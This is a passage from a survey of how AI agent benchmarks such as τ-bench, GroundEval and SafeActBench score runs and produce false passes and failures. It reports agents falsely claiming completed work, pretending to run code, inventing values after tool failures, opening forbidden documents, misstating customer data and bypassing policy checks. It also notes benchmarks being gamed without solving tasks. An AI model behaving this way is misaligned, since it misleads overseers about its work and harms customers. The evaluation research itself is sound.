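| Unclear description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Wrong key | 30 | 4.5% |

Faults in the benchmark itself affected 67 of the 81 tasks (82.7%). The agent also made mistakes in 55 of those 67, so a benchmark fault doesn't mean the agent had really solved the task. The other 12 had no agent mistakes.

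Zanoli and colleagues then changed the program to accept equivalent forms, such as "true" for 1, and removed the 30 columns with wrong keys. They left the unclear descriptions alone because they think agents should be able to handle ambiguity. With the same agent and model, the number of tables that passed rose from 46 to 66 out of 203 (22.66% to 32.51%). Changing only the program raised the number to 61, so most of the gain came from accepting other forms of the same values. For a second agent using the same model, the number rose from 41 to 66.

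Three engineers checked a sample of the columns without knowing either program's verdict. They judged that all 20 sampled columns that only the new program had accepted were equivalent to the key, but so were 7 of the 15 that both programs had rejected. The audit had blamed the failures of those 15 on agent mistakes or unclear descriptions. Either the audit still missed many false failures or the engineers applied a looser standard, and 15 columns are too few to tell which.

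### Replacing the string match with a judge

Some benchmarks abandon exact comparison because of format problems. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that investigate simulated cyberattacks by searching a company's security logs. Each investigation ends with a short answer, such as a network address or an account name. String matching rejected too many useful answers, so the benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge them instead.

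Some agents wrote "The final answer is" before the correct address when the task asked for the address alone. Others gave an email address that contained the correct account name. Wu and colleagues wanted to measure whether agents could investigate an attack, and considered strict formatting a secondary ability. They also gave o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini a prompt with stronger format instructions, because reasoning models like o1-mini struggled with the format. (GPT-4o and these three are now obsolete.)

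Reviewers checked the judge's verdicts on 163 randomly chosen questions. The agents had submitted answers to 132 of them, and the reviewers agreed with the judge on all 132, of which 56 were correct and 76 were wrong. The judge's true error rate is therefore probably below about 2.2%. This is a good result, but the task is easy for a judge because it usually compares one short string with another.

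The check also depends on what the reviewers accepted. When an agent named two accounts and one was right, the judge passed it. Security experts had told Wu and colleagues that narrowing the search to two candidates was helpful. This leniency suits an analyst who will investigate both accounts, but not a program that automatically locks any account the agent names. *LoWAgent*, the multilingual web benchmark, avoids this by failing answers that include an explicitly excluded alternative.

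ExCyTIn-Bench's partial credit gives agents another reason to name several candidates. If the final answer is wrong, the agent earns 0.4 for including the item one step earlier in the recorded investigation, 0.16 for the item before that, and so on. The program adds these amounts, so an agent that lists everything it found can score higher than an agent that gives a single wrong answer.

### Choosing how much to forgive

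Every tolerance that prevents false failures can also create false passes. If a scoring program allows up to two wrong characters so that a misspelled name doesn't count as an error, it will also accept 1946 for 1945 and order 4471 for order 4417. A longer name is usually still recognizable with a typo, but changing one digit of a year produces a different year.

Units can cause the same problem. If a program always treats 0.0441 and 4.41 as equal, it will pass an agent that correctly calculated a percentage and then multiplied it by 100 again. It's safer to state the unit in the task description and convert only answers that name a different one. A program can then accept "4.41%" for 0.0441 without accepting 4.41 on its own. GAIA's scorer can't do this, because it deletes the percent sign before comparing the numbers.

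Whether spaces matter depends on the task. GAIA removes them so that "sea gull" matches "seagull", which is harmless in a one-word answer. In ELT-Bench, agents sometimes trimmed spaces that the original data contained, and Zanoli and colleagues found errors involving spaces in 12 columns across eight databases. They count these among the agents' recurring mistakes because the task was to preserve the data exactly. A program that removed all spaces before comparing would have missed these errors.

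## Well-formed answers that the agent did not earn

An agent can put the right value in the right place without doing the job, as in run C of the refund example. A test of the final text can't detect this, or whether the agent remembered the value, guessed it, or found it in records it had no right to use.

### Claims of work that never happened

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims of completion in 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench by models from eight families. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed the benchmark because they ended in the wrong state. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its last message contained phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", and none that admit failure or hand the customer to a human. Failed runs with only the second kind of phrase counted as honest failures. Human labels matched these phrase-based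 labels in 91.5% of 200 sampled runs.

| Field | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failed runs | Honest failure, share of failed runs | False success, share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |

The state check had already marked all of these runs as failures. They would pass only under a rule that relies on the agent's closing message, and such a rule would wrongly pass about one run in ten in airline and retail. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check and change settings, which may discourage false claims. This explanation is tentative because Advani had only one such domain to study, with 15 false successes.

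GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, making false claims in 13% of its failed runs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 30–35%, Gemini 3 and GLM-5 at about 40–50%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 79%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Because the rates cover only failed runs, a model that rarely fails could have a high rate and still make few false claims.

The phrase search also doesn't test whether each claim is false. If an agent changes a booking correctly but doesn't issue a required refund, "your reservation has been updated" is true even though the run failed. Some of the 616 false successes may therefore be accurate reports of incomplete work.

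The AppWorld results avoid this problem, because agents there finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. In two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those runs (71%) failed the benchmark's tests. A program that trusted the field would have been wrong more often than right. (These runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all long since replaced.)

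Advani then tested how well five LLM judges could detect the false successes on τ²-bench, measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help. Judges tended to accept confident language, and rated honest admissions of failure as worse than false claims of success.

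The AppWorld test compared false successes with honest failures, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. It hadn't in either group, so a perfect judge would have scored 0.5. Advani nevertheless presents the judges' scores, none higher than 0.54, as further evidence that they fail.

As an alternative, Advani trained a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words in a run's text. It takes about a millisecond per run and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it hadn't seen in training. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell below 0.70.

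Advani also reports that if staff can review 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of its sample. The AUROC figures are a better comparison because they don't depend on the share of false successes in each sample. When the classifier flags 10% of runs, half of those are false alarms, so it is a way of choosing which live conversations to review. In a benchmark where the expected state is known, the outcome can be checked directly.

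False claims also occur in other kinds of work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to replace text inputs with dropdown menus. It changed one form, the build passed, and it reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still used text inputs. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, at least one of three LLM judges flagged overclaiming in 54.4% of 1,602 runs. All three flagged it in only 12.9%, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the judge.

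Scoring only the answer gives agents little reason to be honest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that when a tool fails, an invented value and an honest report of the failure get the same score if both count as wrong answers. The invented value also has some chance of being right.

### Right answers from memory, leaks and luck

Many questions that seem to require a web search don't. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all tools from agents and gave them questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. MiniMax M2.5 still scored 44.5, and search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 20.4 without tools but gained 49.4 points from search. Their totals of 73.0 and 69.8 look similar, although one model depended much more on searching. (Both date from May 2026 or earlier.)

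Whether an answer from memory is a false pass depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. GAIA deliberately allows such answers, but in a benchmark meant to measure search, they earn the agent credit for searching it didn't do.

An agent that searches the web may find the benchmark's own answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the web-research agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which has Indian medical entrance questions, the agent opened pages containing the answer for about 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 90% of the questions where its searches turned up no sign of the benchmark.

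The effect of these leaks on the total score is harder to establish. The paper's largest estimate is about 4 percentage points, on 149 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of those questions, which could raise the score by at most 2 points. On another set of 100 questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the answer for 60, but it could already answer nearly all of the questions without them, scoring 97% with search turned off and 99% with it on.

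Gritta, Paul and colleagues (*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, 2026) wrote checklists for 15 GAIA questions to see how agents reach their answers. They had noticed agents retrieving leaked GAIA answers, so they also wrote five new questions. The checklist items cover steps such as opening a particular source or using a calculation tool. An LLM judge reads the whole run, including the tool calls, and marks each item yes or no. The compliance score is the percentage of items marked yes, and a weighted version gives more important steps more weight.

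One new question asks how many points Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in the race after Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer and had a weighted compliance score of 84. It lost credit only for adding up the points without a code tool. GPT-4.1-mini followed the process more closely and scored 97, but it picked the wrong drivers and got the answer wrong. o3-mini never checked the race calendar, chose the wrong race and pretended to run code. It scored 25.

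| Model | New questions: compliance | New questions: correct | GAIA: compliance | GAIA: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 3 of 5 | 70.2 | 5 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 2 of 5 | 44.3 | 6 of 15 |

On GAIA, o3-mini answered one more question correctly than GPT-4.1-mini, despite lower compliance. With so few questions, a one-answer difference means little, but the difference in compliance is large. These models have since been replaced by newer ones.

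The results don't include a count of correct answers that came from shortcuts, so the rate of false passes is unknown. A low compliance score also doesn't prove that an answer was unearned. GPT-4.1 found the five drivers and added their points correctly, and few users would object that it did the sum without a tool. Some checklists require an exact web address, so they could penalise an agent that reads the same facts elsewhere, just as a single reference path could. The agent can still earn credit for the other items.

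Programs can also score well without attempting the work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. Most of these benchmarks use test suites or scripts, so the result applies more to automatic scoring in general than to answer matching.

### True answers from forbidden evidence

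Suppose a company asks an agent whether Morgan, an employee, could have known on 5 March that the customer Acme was likely to leave. The agent finds a report from 12 March that names Acme, and answers yes. If Morgan had received a warning email on 3 March, yes is the right answer, but the agent never found the email. It relied on a document that didn't exist on the date in question, and a value test would pass it anyway. (If there was no earlier warning, the right answer is no, and the value test would catch the mistake.)

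Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, proposes scoring the evidence as well as the answer. A program compares the agent's recorded tool calls with a specification that a person has reviewed. It applies four main rules:

1. Time: the agent may not use documents created after the date in the question.
2. Access: it may use only systems open to the person the question is about.
3. Search coverage: before saying that something doesn't exist, it must look in all the places where it should be.
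4. Cause: before saying that one event caused another, it must find records of both and identify a valid link.

The final score combines an answer score and a path score, both from 0 to 1, and then applies a penalty:

score = (answer weight × answer score + path weight × path score) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate of time and access violations across the agent's tool calls. A rate of 50% cuts the score to a quarter. The path weight is 0.6 for questions about what someone could have known, 0.7 for questions about whether something is missing, and 0.5 for questions about causes. As with CORE's path correctness, one violation in a long run lowers the score only slightly, so a company with strict privacy rules would need to fail any run with a violation.

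In one of Flynt's cases, the question is whether Patty, who works in HR, could have known about a design discussion between Jax and Morgan. HR staff can't read meeting transcripts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened four transcripts, found that Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues, and answered yes, but the expected answer was no. GroundEval recorded seven access violations and gave the run an answer score of 0, a path score of 0.384 and a final score of 0.230.

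That final score is exactly 0.6 × 0.384, so the published figure seems to leave out the penalty for the seven violations. The expected answer is also debatable, because people who attend a meeting know what was said there even if they cannot read the transcript. Patty may have attended a different meeting, but permission to read a record is still an imperfect test of what someone could have known.

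All three of Flynt's worked cases end in wrong answers, which a comparison with the expected value would also have caught. They show how the rules work, but not how often agents reach correct answers from forbidden evidence. The tests also show that guessing can score well. On 39 questions about whether something had happened, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an average answer score of 0.487 without tools and 0.359 with them, so scoring only the answers would have ranked the agent higher when it checked nothing.

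GroundEval can detect what an agent opened, but not what it relied on. It still records a violation if an agent opens a forbidden document and then answers from a permitted one. It can also give full marks to an agent that opens the right document, ignores it and guesses correctly.

### Questions that are hard to answer without the work

A benchmark designer can reply that the problem is in the questions, not in the practice of scoring answers. If a correct answer is very hard to reach without doing the work, it is good evidence that the agent did the work, and nobody needs to inspect the path. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) takes this approach with 800 questions about recent facts that models can't have learned in training. Even leading models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. The questions will become less useful as new models learn those facts, so a program regularly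 writes replacements.

Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, go further and invent the whole company. Code generates its customers, contracts, support tickets and recorded calls, so a model can't already know the facts. For one question, the agent must work out the service credit, a discount for poor service, that the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics, and give the percentage, the first month it applies and the number of months it covers.

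The contract record shows a credit of 0. But on a recorded call, a salesperson promised a credit of five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, up to 15. The credit would run from the first such month. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in December 2023 and in March, May and September 2024. Four months would give 20%, so the maximum of 15% applies. The credit covers the ten months from December 2023 through September 2024, when the contract ended.

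Every question of this kind has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | Service-credit question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence available | The agent can get everything it needs from the company's systems | The call, the tickets and the contract are all there |
| Answer unique | The data allow only one answer | Dovewood has exactly one contract |
| Obvious answer wrong | The record named in the question gives a wrong answer | The contract shows 0% |
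| Answer exact | A program can compare every value, and all must match | 15, 2023-12 and 10 |

The third condition does most to prevent shortcuts, because an agent that stops at the contract fails. The fourth condition makes a lucky guess unlikely, since the agent must get three values right.

Gruenbaum and colleagues gave eight such questions to 12 agents, three times each. The agents combined six models with two programs, only one of which could run code. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 18 of 24 runs correct without code and 15 with it. GPT-6 Astra got 13 and 12, and no other agent got more than 6. Newer versions have replaced both models. Only 10 of 36 runs got the service credit right. On the two hardest questions, where agents had to choose the right record among several similar ones, one of the 72 runs was correct.

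A correct answer to these hard questions can still hide mistakes. In the Dovewood case, an agent could overlook the March, May or September ticket and still get all three values right, because three months are enough to reach the maximum. If it also ignored the maximum, it would still be right, since three times five is 15. A designer could avoid this by choosing a customer with only two qualifying months, so that missing either one would change the percentage.

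An agent might also learn the pattern, because the salesperson's promise has the same wording in every generated company. When Gruenbaum and colleagues generated a second company, the answer was again 15% from December 2023, and only the number of months changed, from 10 to 13. The benchmark grades only the final values, and its result files don't include the tool calls. Readers therefore can't tell from those files whether an agent that answered correctly worked through the tickets or found the answer some other way.

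The four conditions also don't cover permission. The salesperson says on the call that the credit isn't in the contract yet. A real company might want the agent to check whether a manager had approved the credit, or might bar the agent from listening to sales calls. An agent that ignored either rule would still give the expected answer.

The refund shop's identity check has the same problem, because the agent can find the kettle's price without running the check. A designer could make `verify_identity` return a random code and require that code in the final JSON. An agent that skipped the check would then fail the value test, but one that paid the refund before checking the customer's identity would still pass.

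## τ-bench: comparing the final database and looking for required words

Each task in τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024) simulates a conversation between a customer and an agent that works for a shop or an airline. The benchmark checks both the company's database and the agent's replies. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, maintains τ-bench, and several other groups have audited it.

### How a run passes

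A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has the company's policy and tools that read or change its database. When the conversation ends, a program scores the run in three steps:

1. It executes the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database to get the expected final state.
2. It checks that the agent left the database in exactly that state.
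3. It searches the agent's messages for any text the task requires, such as an amount.

The run passes only if the databases match and every required string appears. There is no partial credit.

In the kettle example, the required string could be "38.50". Run C fails because it never issued the refund. Run D passes because the program accepts the amount anywhere in the agent's messages, not only in JSON. Run B also passes, even though it skipped the identity check.

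The string search ignores the rest of the sentence, so "The price wasn't 38.50 euros" would also pass. This matters most when the customer only asks a question, because comparing the databases then can't reveal the mistake.

Comparing whole databases is fair only if each task has a single correct outcome. The designers tried to write customer instructions that ensure this, but didn't always succeed. *SABER* (2025) found retail customers who ask to "pay with the credit card" but have several on file. An agent that picks a different card from the one in the reference solution fails.

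The airline tasks have worse problems. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page on the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults. Its page on the other 26 describes the kinds of fault it excludes, such as answer keys that include flight cancellations the policy forbids. An agent has to break the policy to pass such a task.

### Scores for repeated runs

An agent may handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

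pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is 0 if b is greater than a. The benchmark averages the results over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs. For k = 1, pass^k and pass@k are both 0.75. For k = 2, pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5, while pass@2 is 1 because any two runs include at least one success. For k = 4, pass^4 is 0 and pass@4 is 1. Pass^k should matter more to a shop, because it can't run the agent several times on the same refund request and keep only the best result.

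### Why doing nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested a do-nothing agent that returns an empty reply. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent using GPT-4o, an older model, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, explains the rule and refuses. The reference actions therefore leave the database unchanged, so an empty reply passes if the task doesn't require any particular words.

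Repeating the test doesn't expose the problem. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% for any k, while the score of an inconsistent agent falls as k rises. Real agents can benefit from the same flaw. An agent that refuses a request because it misread the policy gets the same credit as one that refuses for the right reason.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a program that prints the entire database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. The small gain came from tasks whose required text appears word for word in the database.

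uiuc-kang-lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the auditors' code repository, announced a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38%, without describing the change. In general, a fix has to require something that an inactive agent won't produce, such as a lookup of the booking or a correct reason for the refusal.

### What τ²-bench and τ³-bench changed

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has tools too. The agent might have to ask her to turn off airplane mode, because it can't operate her phone itself. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. (Newer models have replaced both.)

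A program builds each telecom task from small faults with known solutions. A run passes if certain statements about the final state are true, such as that the phone has service. Barres and colleagues checked that no task counts as solved until every step of its solution has run, so an agent that does nothing can't pass. But the statements cover only part of the state, so an agent that restores the connection and also switches the customer to a plan she didn't ask for might pass. A comparison of the whole database would detect that change.

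τ²-bench lets a task's author combine five kinds of check: the database comparison, the required strings, statements about the final state, statements about the conversation in ordinary language, and a list of calls that must appear in the run. With the last of these, an author can require a lookup before a refusal.

The telecom tasks also made the simulated customers more reliable. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the retail conversations they examined and critical errors in 12%. The telecom figures were 16% and 6%. Some failed runs in the older tasks may therefore have been caused by the simulated customer's errors.

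Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice conversations and banking tasks in which the agent must search 698 documents to find the relevant rules. Success on the banking tasks still depends on whether the agent makes the right changes to the database. Sierra describes one task in which skipping a step or doing the steps in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong final state. In tasks like this, comparing the final database also tests whether the agent followed the procedure.

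The release also corrected more than 75 tasks, according to *tau2 bench*, Sierra's code repository. Many of the corrections came from the *SABER* audit. They removed wrong expected actions and clarified ambiguous instructions.

τ³-bench is the current version, and Harbor's *tau3-bench* lists 375 tasks in its four fields. The maintainers now mark the original code as outdated, as the reference entry *τ-bench* notes. By 2026, leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The bank was much harder. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of its tasks at release, with a pass^4 of 9.3%, and Barres, in *news*, gives a best score of 37.4% in May 2026. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*, a repeated test of models on the older airline tasks, Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% on October 29, 2026. Newer models have since replaced both.

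### Adding six conditions to success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how many successful runs contain violations. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Newer models have replaced all of these. GPT-5 then served as the LLM judge. It read each whole conversation, with the policy and the expected solution, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on six conditions:

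| Condition | What the agent must do | A violation in a successful run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy compliance | Act within the rules | Offering a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer |
| Policy faithfulness | State the rules correctly | Inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | Do what it says it has done or will do | Agreeing to a transfer but never making it |
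| Data faithfulness | Report the data correctly | Giving a total of $282 when the records imply $542 |
| Intent adherence | Respect the customer's wishes | Charging $209 after the customer agreed to $69 |
| Question fulfilment | Answer each question or explain why not | Transferring the customer with a question unanswered |

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it passes τ-bench but violates any of these six conditions. Their stricter score, the gated success rate, counts only runs that pass τ-bench and meet all six.

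| Field | Model | Success | Gated success | Successes with a violation | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 | Gated pass@4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
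| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Between 27% and 78% of runs counted as successes included at least one violation. In retail, applying the conditions also reverses the ranking of two models. Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success (0.68 to 0.61) but lower on gated success (0.16 to 0.27). The airline ranking stays the same.

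GPT-5 attempted each retail task four times. It completed 87% of the tasks without a violation in at least one attempt, but only 24% in all four.

### What these violations did to the customer

The database comparison limits which corrupt successes are possible. If an agent pays a refund that the reference doesn't include, the databases differ and the run fails. A run that passes can contain a forbidden change only if the agent later undid it or the reference made the same change. In one successful run, Mistral-Large-3 cancelled a booking for a reason the policy doesn't allow. In another, it changed a flight's destination, which the policy forbids. The answer keys for those tasks may well be wrong, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found for some of the original airline tasks.

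Most of the other violations concern what the agent told someone, and they vary greatly in importance. In one airline task, Mei Brown falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It then transferred her to a human colleague, calling her a "Gold member" in the transfer note and asking for an exception. The run passed because the task required only the profile lookup and an unchanged database. A colleague who trusted the note could have given her benefits she wasn't entitled to.

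Kimi-K2-Thinking moved another customer to the correct flights, so the database matched. But it told him the second flight left at 5 pm when the record showed 11 pm, an error that would have left him waiting at the airport for six hours.

In a third case, Kimi-K2-Thinking said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but left out an exception for cabin upgrades. This could mislead a customer who wants an upgrade, but might not matter to others. All three runs get the same gated score, as would a run that issued a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk in future work.

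Their detailed results for the airline allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of conditions matters. The 50 tasks and four attempts give 200 runs per model, from which the number of successes follows:

| Model | Successful runs | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by hand | Flagged for policy compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 120 | 32 | 30 | 13 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 96 | 36 | 34 | 14 |
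| Mistral-Large-3 | 80 | 63 | 60 | 23 |

Counting only policy compliance violations lowers the share of successes with a violation from 27% to 11% for GPT-5, from 38% to 15% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and from 79% to 29% for Mistral-Large-3. The lower figures still include offers the agent never carried out and unnecessary transfers to a human.

The reversal in retail might also depend on the choice of conditions. Mistral-Large-3 complied with the policy in 50% of its retail runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 73%, but these averages include failed runs. Between 18% and 50% of Mistral-Large-3's runs were both successful and compliant, depending on how many of the violations occurred in failed runs. The range for Kimi-K2-Thinking is 34% to 61%, so either model could have the higher share of successful, compliant runs.

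### How far to trust the judge

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 124 of them (95%). They also confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen verdicts on errors that a program couldn't check. The judge's findings of error therefore seem mostly correct, though its designers did the checking themselves.

The airline review left out the roughly 165 unflagged successes, so it could not catch violations the judge missed. The true share of corrupt successes could therefore be higher than reported.

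Missed violations matter particularly for GPT-5, which judged its own runs. The proportion of confirmed flags was similar for all three models, so there is no sign that GPT-5 wrongly flagged the other models' runs more often than its own. But the review wouldn't have caught violations that GPT-5 missed in its own runs. To reach Kimi-K2-Thinking's 38% in the airline tasks, GPT-5 would need violations in 13 of its 88 unflagged successes, which is possible. In retail, about 40% of its unflagged successes would need to contain one, which seems much less likely. The reversal between the other two models doesn't depend on how GPT-5 judged its own runs.

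A program checked the judge's flags for unnecessary or forbidden calls by looking for calls the agent made that were not in the expected solution. It confirmed 215 of 238 flags. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a harmless extra call would also confirm a flag.

### A success that depended on the conversation ending early

One of the flagged runs shows that the expected database can also be too narrow. Sophia Taylor wants to cancel a basic economy flight because of a family emergency or, failing that, to change the date or add insurance. The policy allows none of these, so the reference solution leaves the database unchanged.

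GPT-5 refused all three requests. (It also tried to transfer her to a human after she had ruled that out, which was a real violation.) It then offered her a new flight for $186, which the policy allows, and she accepted. But the simulated customer's message saying "yes" also included a marker that ends the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking.

The run passed because the database hadn't changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking she wanted, the run would have failed the full database comparison, even though the task's written statements require only that the agent not cancel or change the old reservation. An agent that never replied would also pass under the conditions that Cao and colleagues list for this task.

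### Violations that may not matter

AgentPex, a program introduced in *Willful Disobedience*, checks for a wider range of violations. A language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. LLM judges then compare the run with those rules and score it out of 100. *Willful Disobedience* applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all since replaced by newer models.

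One airline run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect τ²-bench score. The customer had seven reservations and suspected that some were mistakes. The agent found the conflicting flights, and she asked it to cancel two of them, which it did. AgentPex gave the run 85 and listed nine faults:

- Four messages contained both text for the customer and a tool call.
- Four remarks were subjective or too polite, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense".
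- The agent didn't look up the reservations again after cancelling them.

The policy does forbid sending text and a tool call together. Breaking this rule could matter if the airline's software can't display the combined message, or if the agent announces a result before the tool has returned it. Otherwise the customer would hardly notice.

The missing lookup is a different kind of fault, because the requirement for it comes from a plan that AgentPex's own model predicted. A second lookup is sensible if cancellations can fail silently. In this run the final database was correct, so the agent lost points for omitting a check that would have found no error.

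The remarks about style seem to have determined the overall score. AgentPex gave the agent's wording 85, and the overall score can't exceed the lowest score among the most important checks. An airline would have to read the list of faults to learn that the agent had done nothing worrying.

Whether a violation matters depends on what the rule protects. The kettle shop's identity check protects customers from fraud. Confirming a cancellation before processing it protects them from losing a booking they wanted. A shop could reasonably fail any run that breaks rules like these and report remarks about tone separately.

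### Checking what the agent knew before it acted

Many important rules make a change depend on a fact, such as whether a charge is a duplicate. An agent that refunds a charge without checking, because the customer says it is a duplicate, still passes the database comparison when the customer is right. The agent fails only in tasks where the refund is wrong.

According to *From Evidence to Action*, Rabinovich and colleagues showed in *Near-Miss* (2026) that agents can bypass policy checks and still reach the right final state. Bypassing the checks could easily have caused an error in these cases.

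SafeActBench, the benchmark in *From Evidence to Action*, tests for this directly. For each consequential call, the task's author lists the facts the agent must establish first. A program replays the run and records every fact the agent obtains, with its source and the person or object it concerns. At each consequential call, the program checks that every required fact is already on record. The agent can gather the facts in any order.

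For the kettle refund, the required facts could be that the customer's identity matches and that order 4417 cost 38.50 euros. In runs A and D, the agent establishes both before paying. Run B fails at the refund because the agent never established the customer's identity.

The benchmark has 656 cases. In 86 of them, the agent only decides whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. In another 175, the agent should change nothing but must first complete the relevant investigation, so an agent that does nothing at all fails. The rest require one or more changes, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones.

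The table shows the percentage of cases that each model passed when it ran in its own company's agent software:

| Model | Decision only | Investigate, change nothing | One change | Chain of changes | Changes with several valid orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
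| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |

Newer models have replaced at least the first two. All five did far better when they only had to judge a proposed action. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because the decision cases are different tasks with only three possible answers. But *From Evidence to Action* also found that agents usually carried out a single change correctly once they had the required facts. They more often went wrong earlier, by investigating too little or acting before they had finished investigating.

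The results depend on the authors' lists, which the agents can't see. If a list includes an unnecessary lookup, the benchmark fails an agent that had good reason to skip it. All 656 reference solutions pass, which shows that every case is solvable but not that every listed fact is necessary.

Like GroundEval, the check doesn't show whether the agent used the facts it found. GPT-5 looked up Mei Brown's membership before it passed her to a colleague as a Gold member, so it would have satisfied a rule that required only the lookup.

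## An audit of 496 verdicts from four tool-use benchmarks

Most studies of wrong verdicts look at one benchmark, which makes their error rates hard to compare. An audit published in July 2026 used the same human review for runs from four benchmarks. Three experts read the full runs, including the tool calls, their results and the changes to the environment, and decided whether the agent had done the task. They disagreed with 92 of the 496 official verdicts, or 18.5%.

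| Benchmark | What decides the verdict | Agent's model | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | Final database and required text | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 6–17% |
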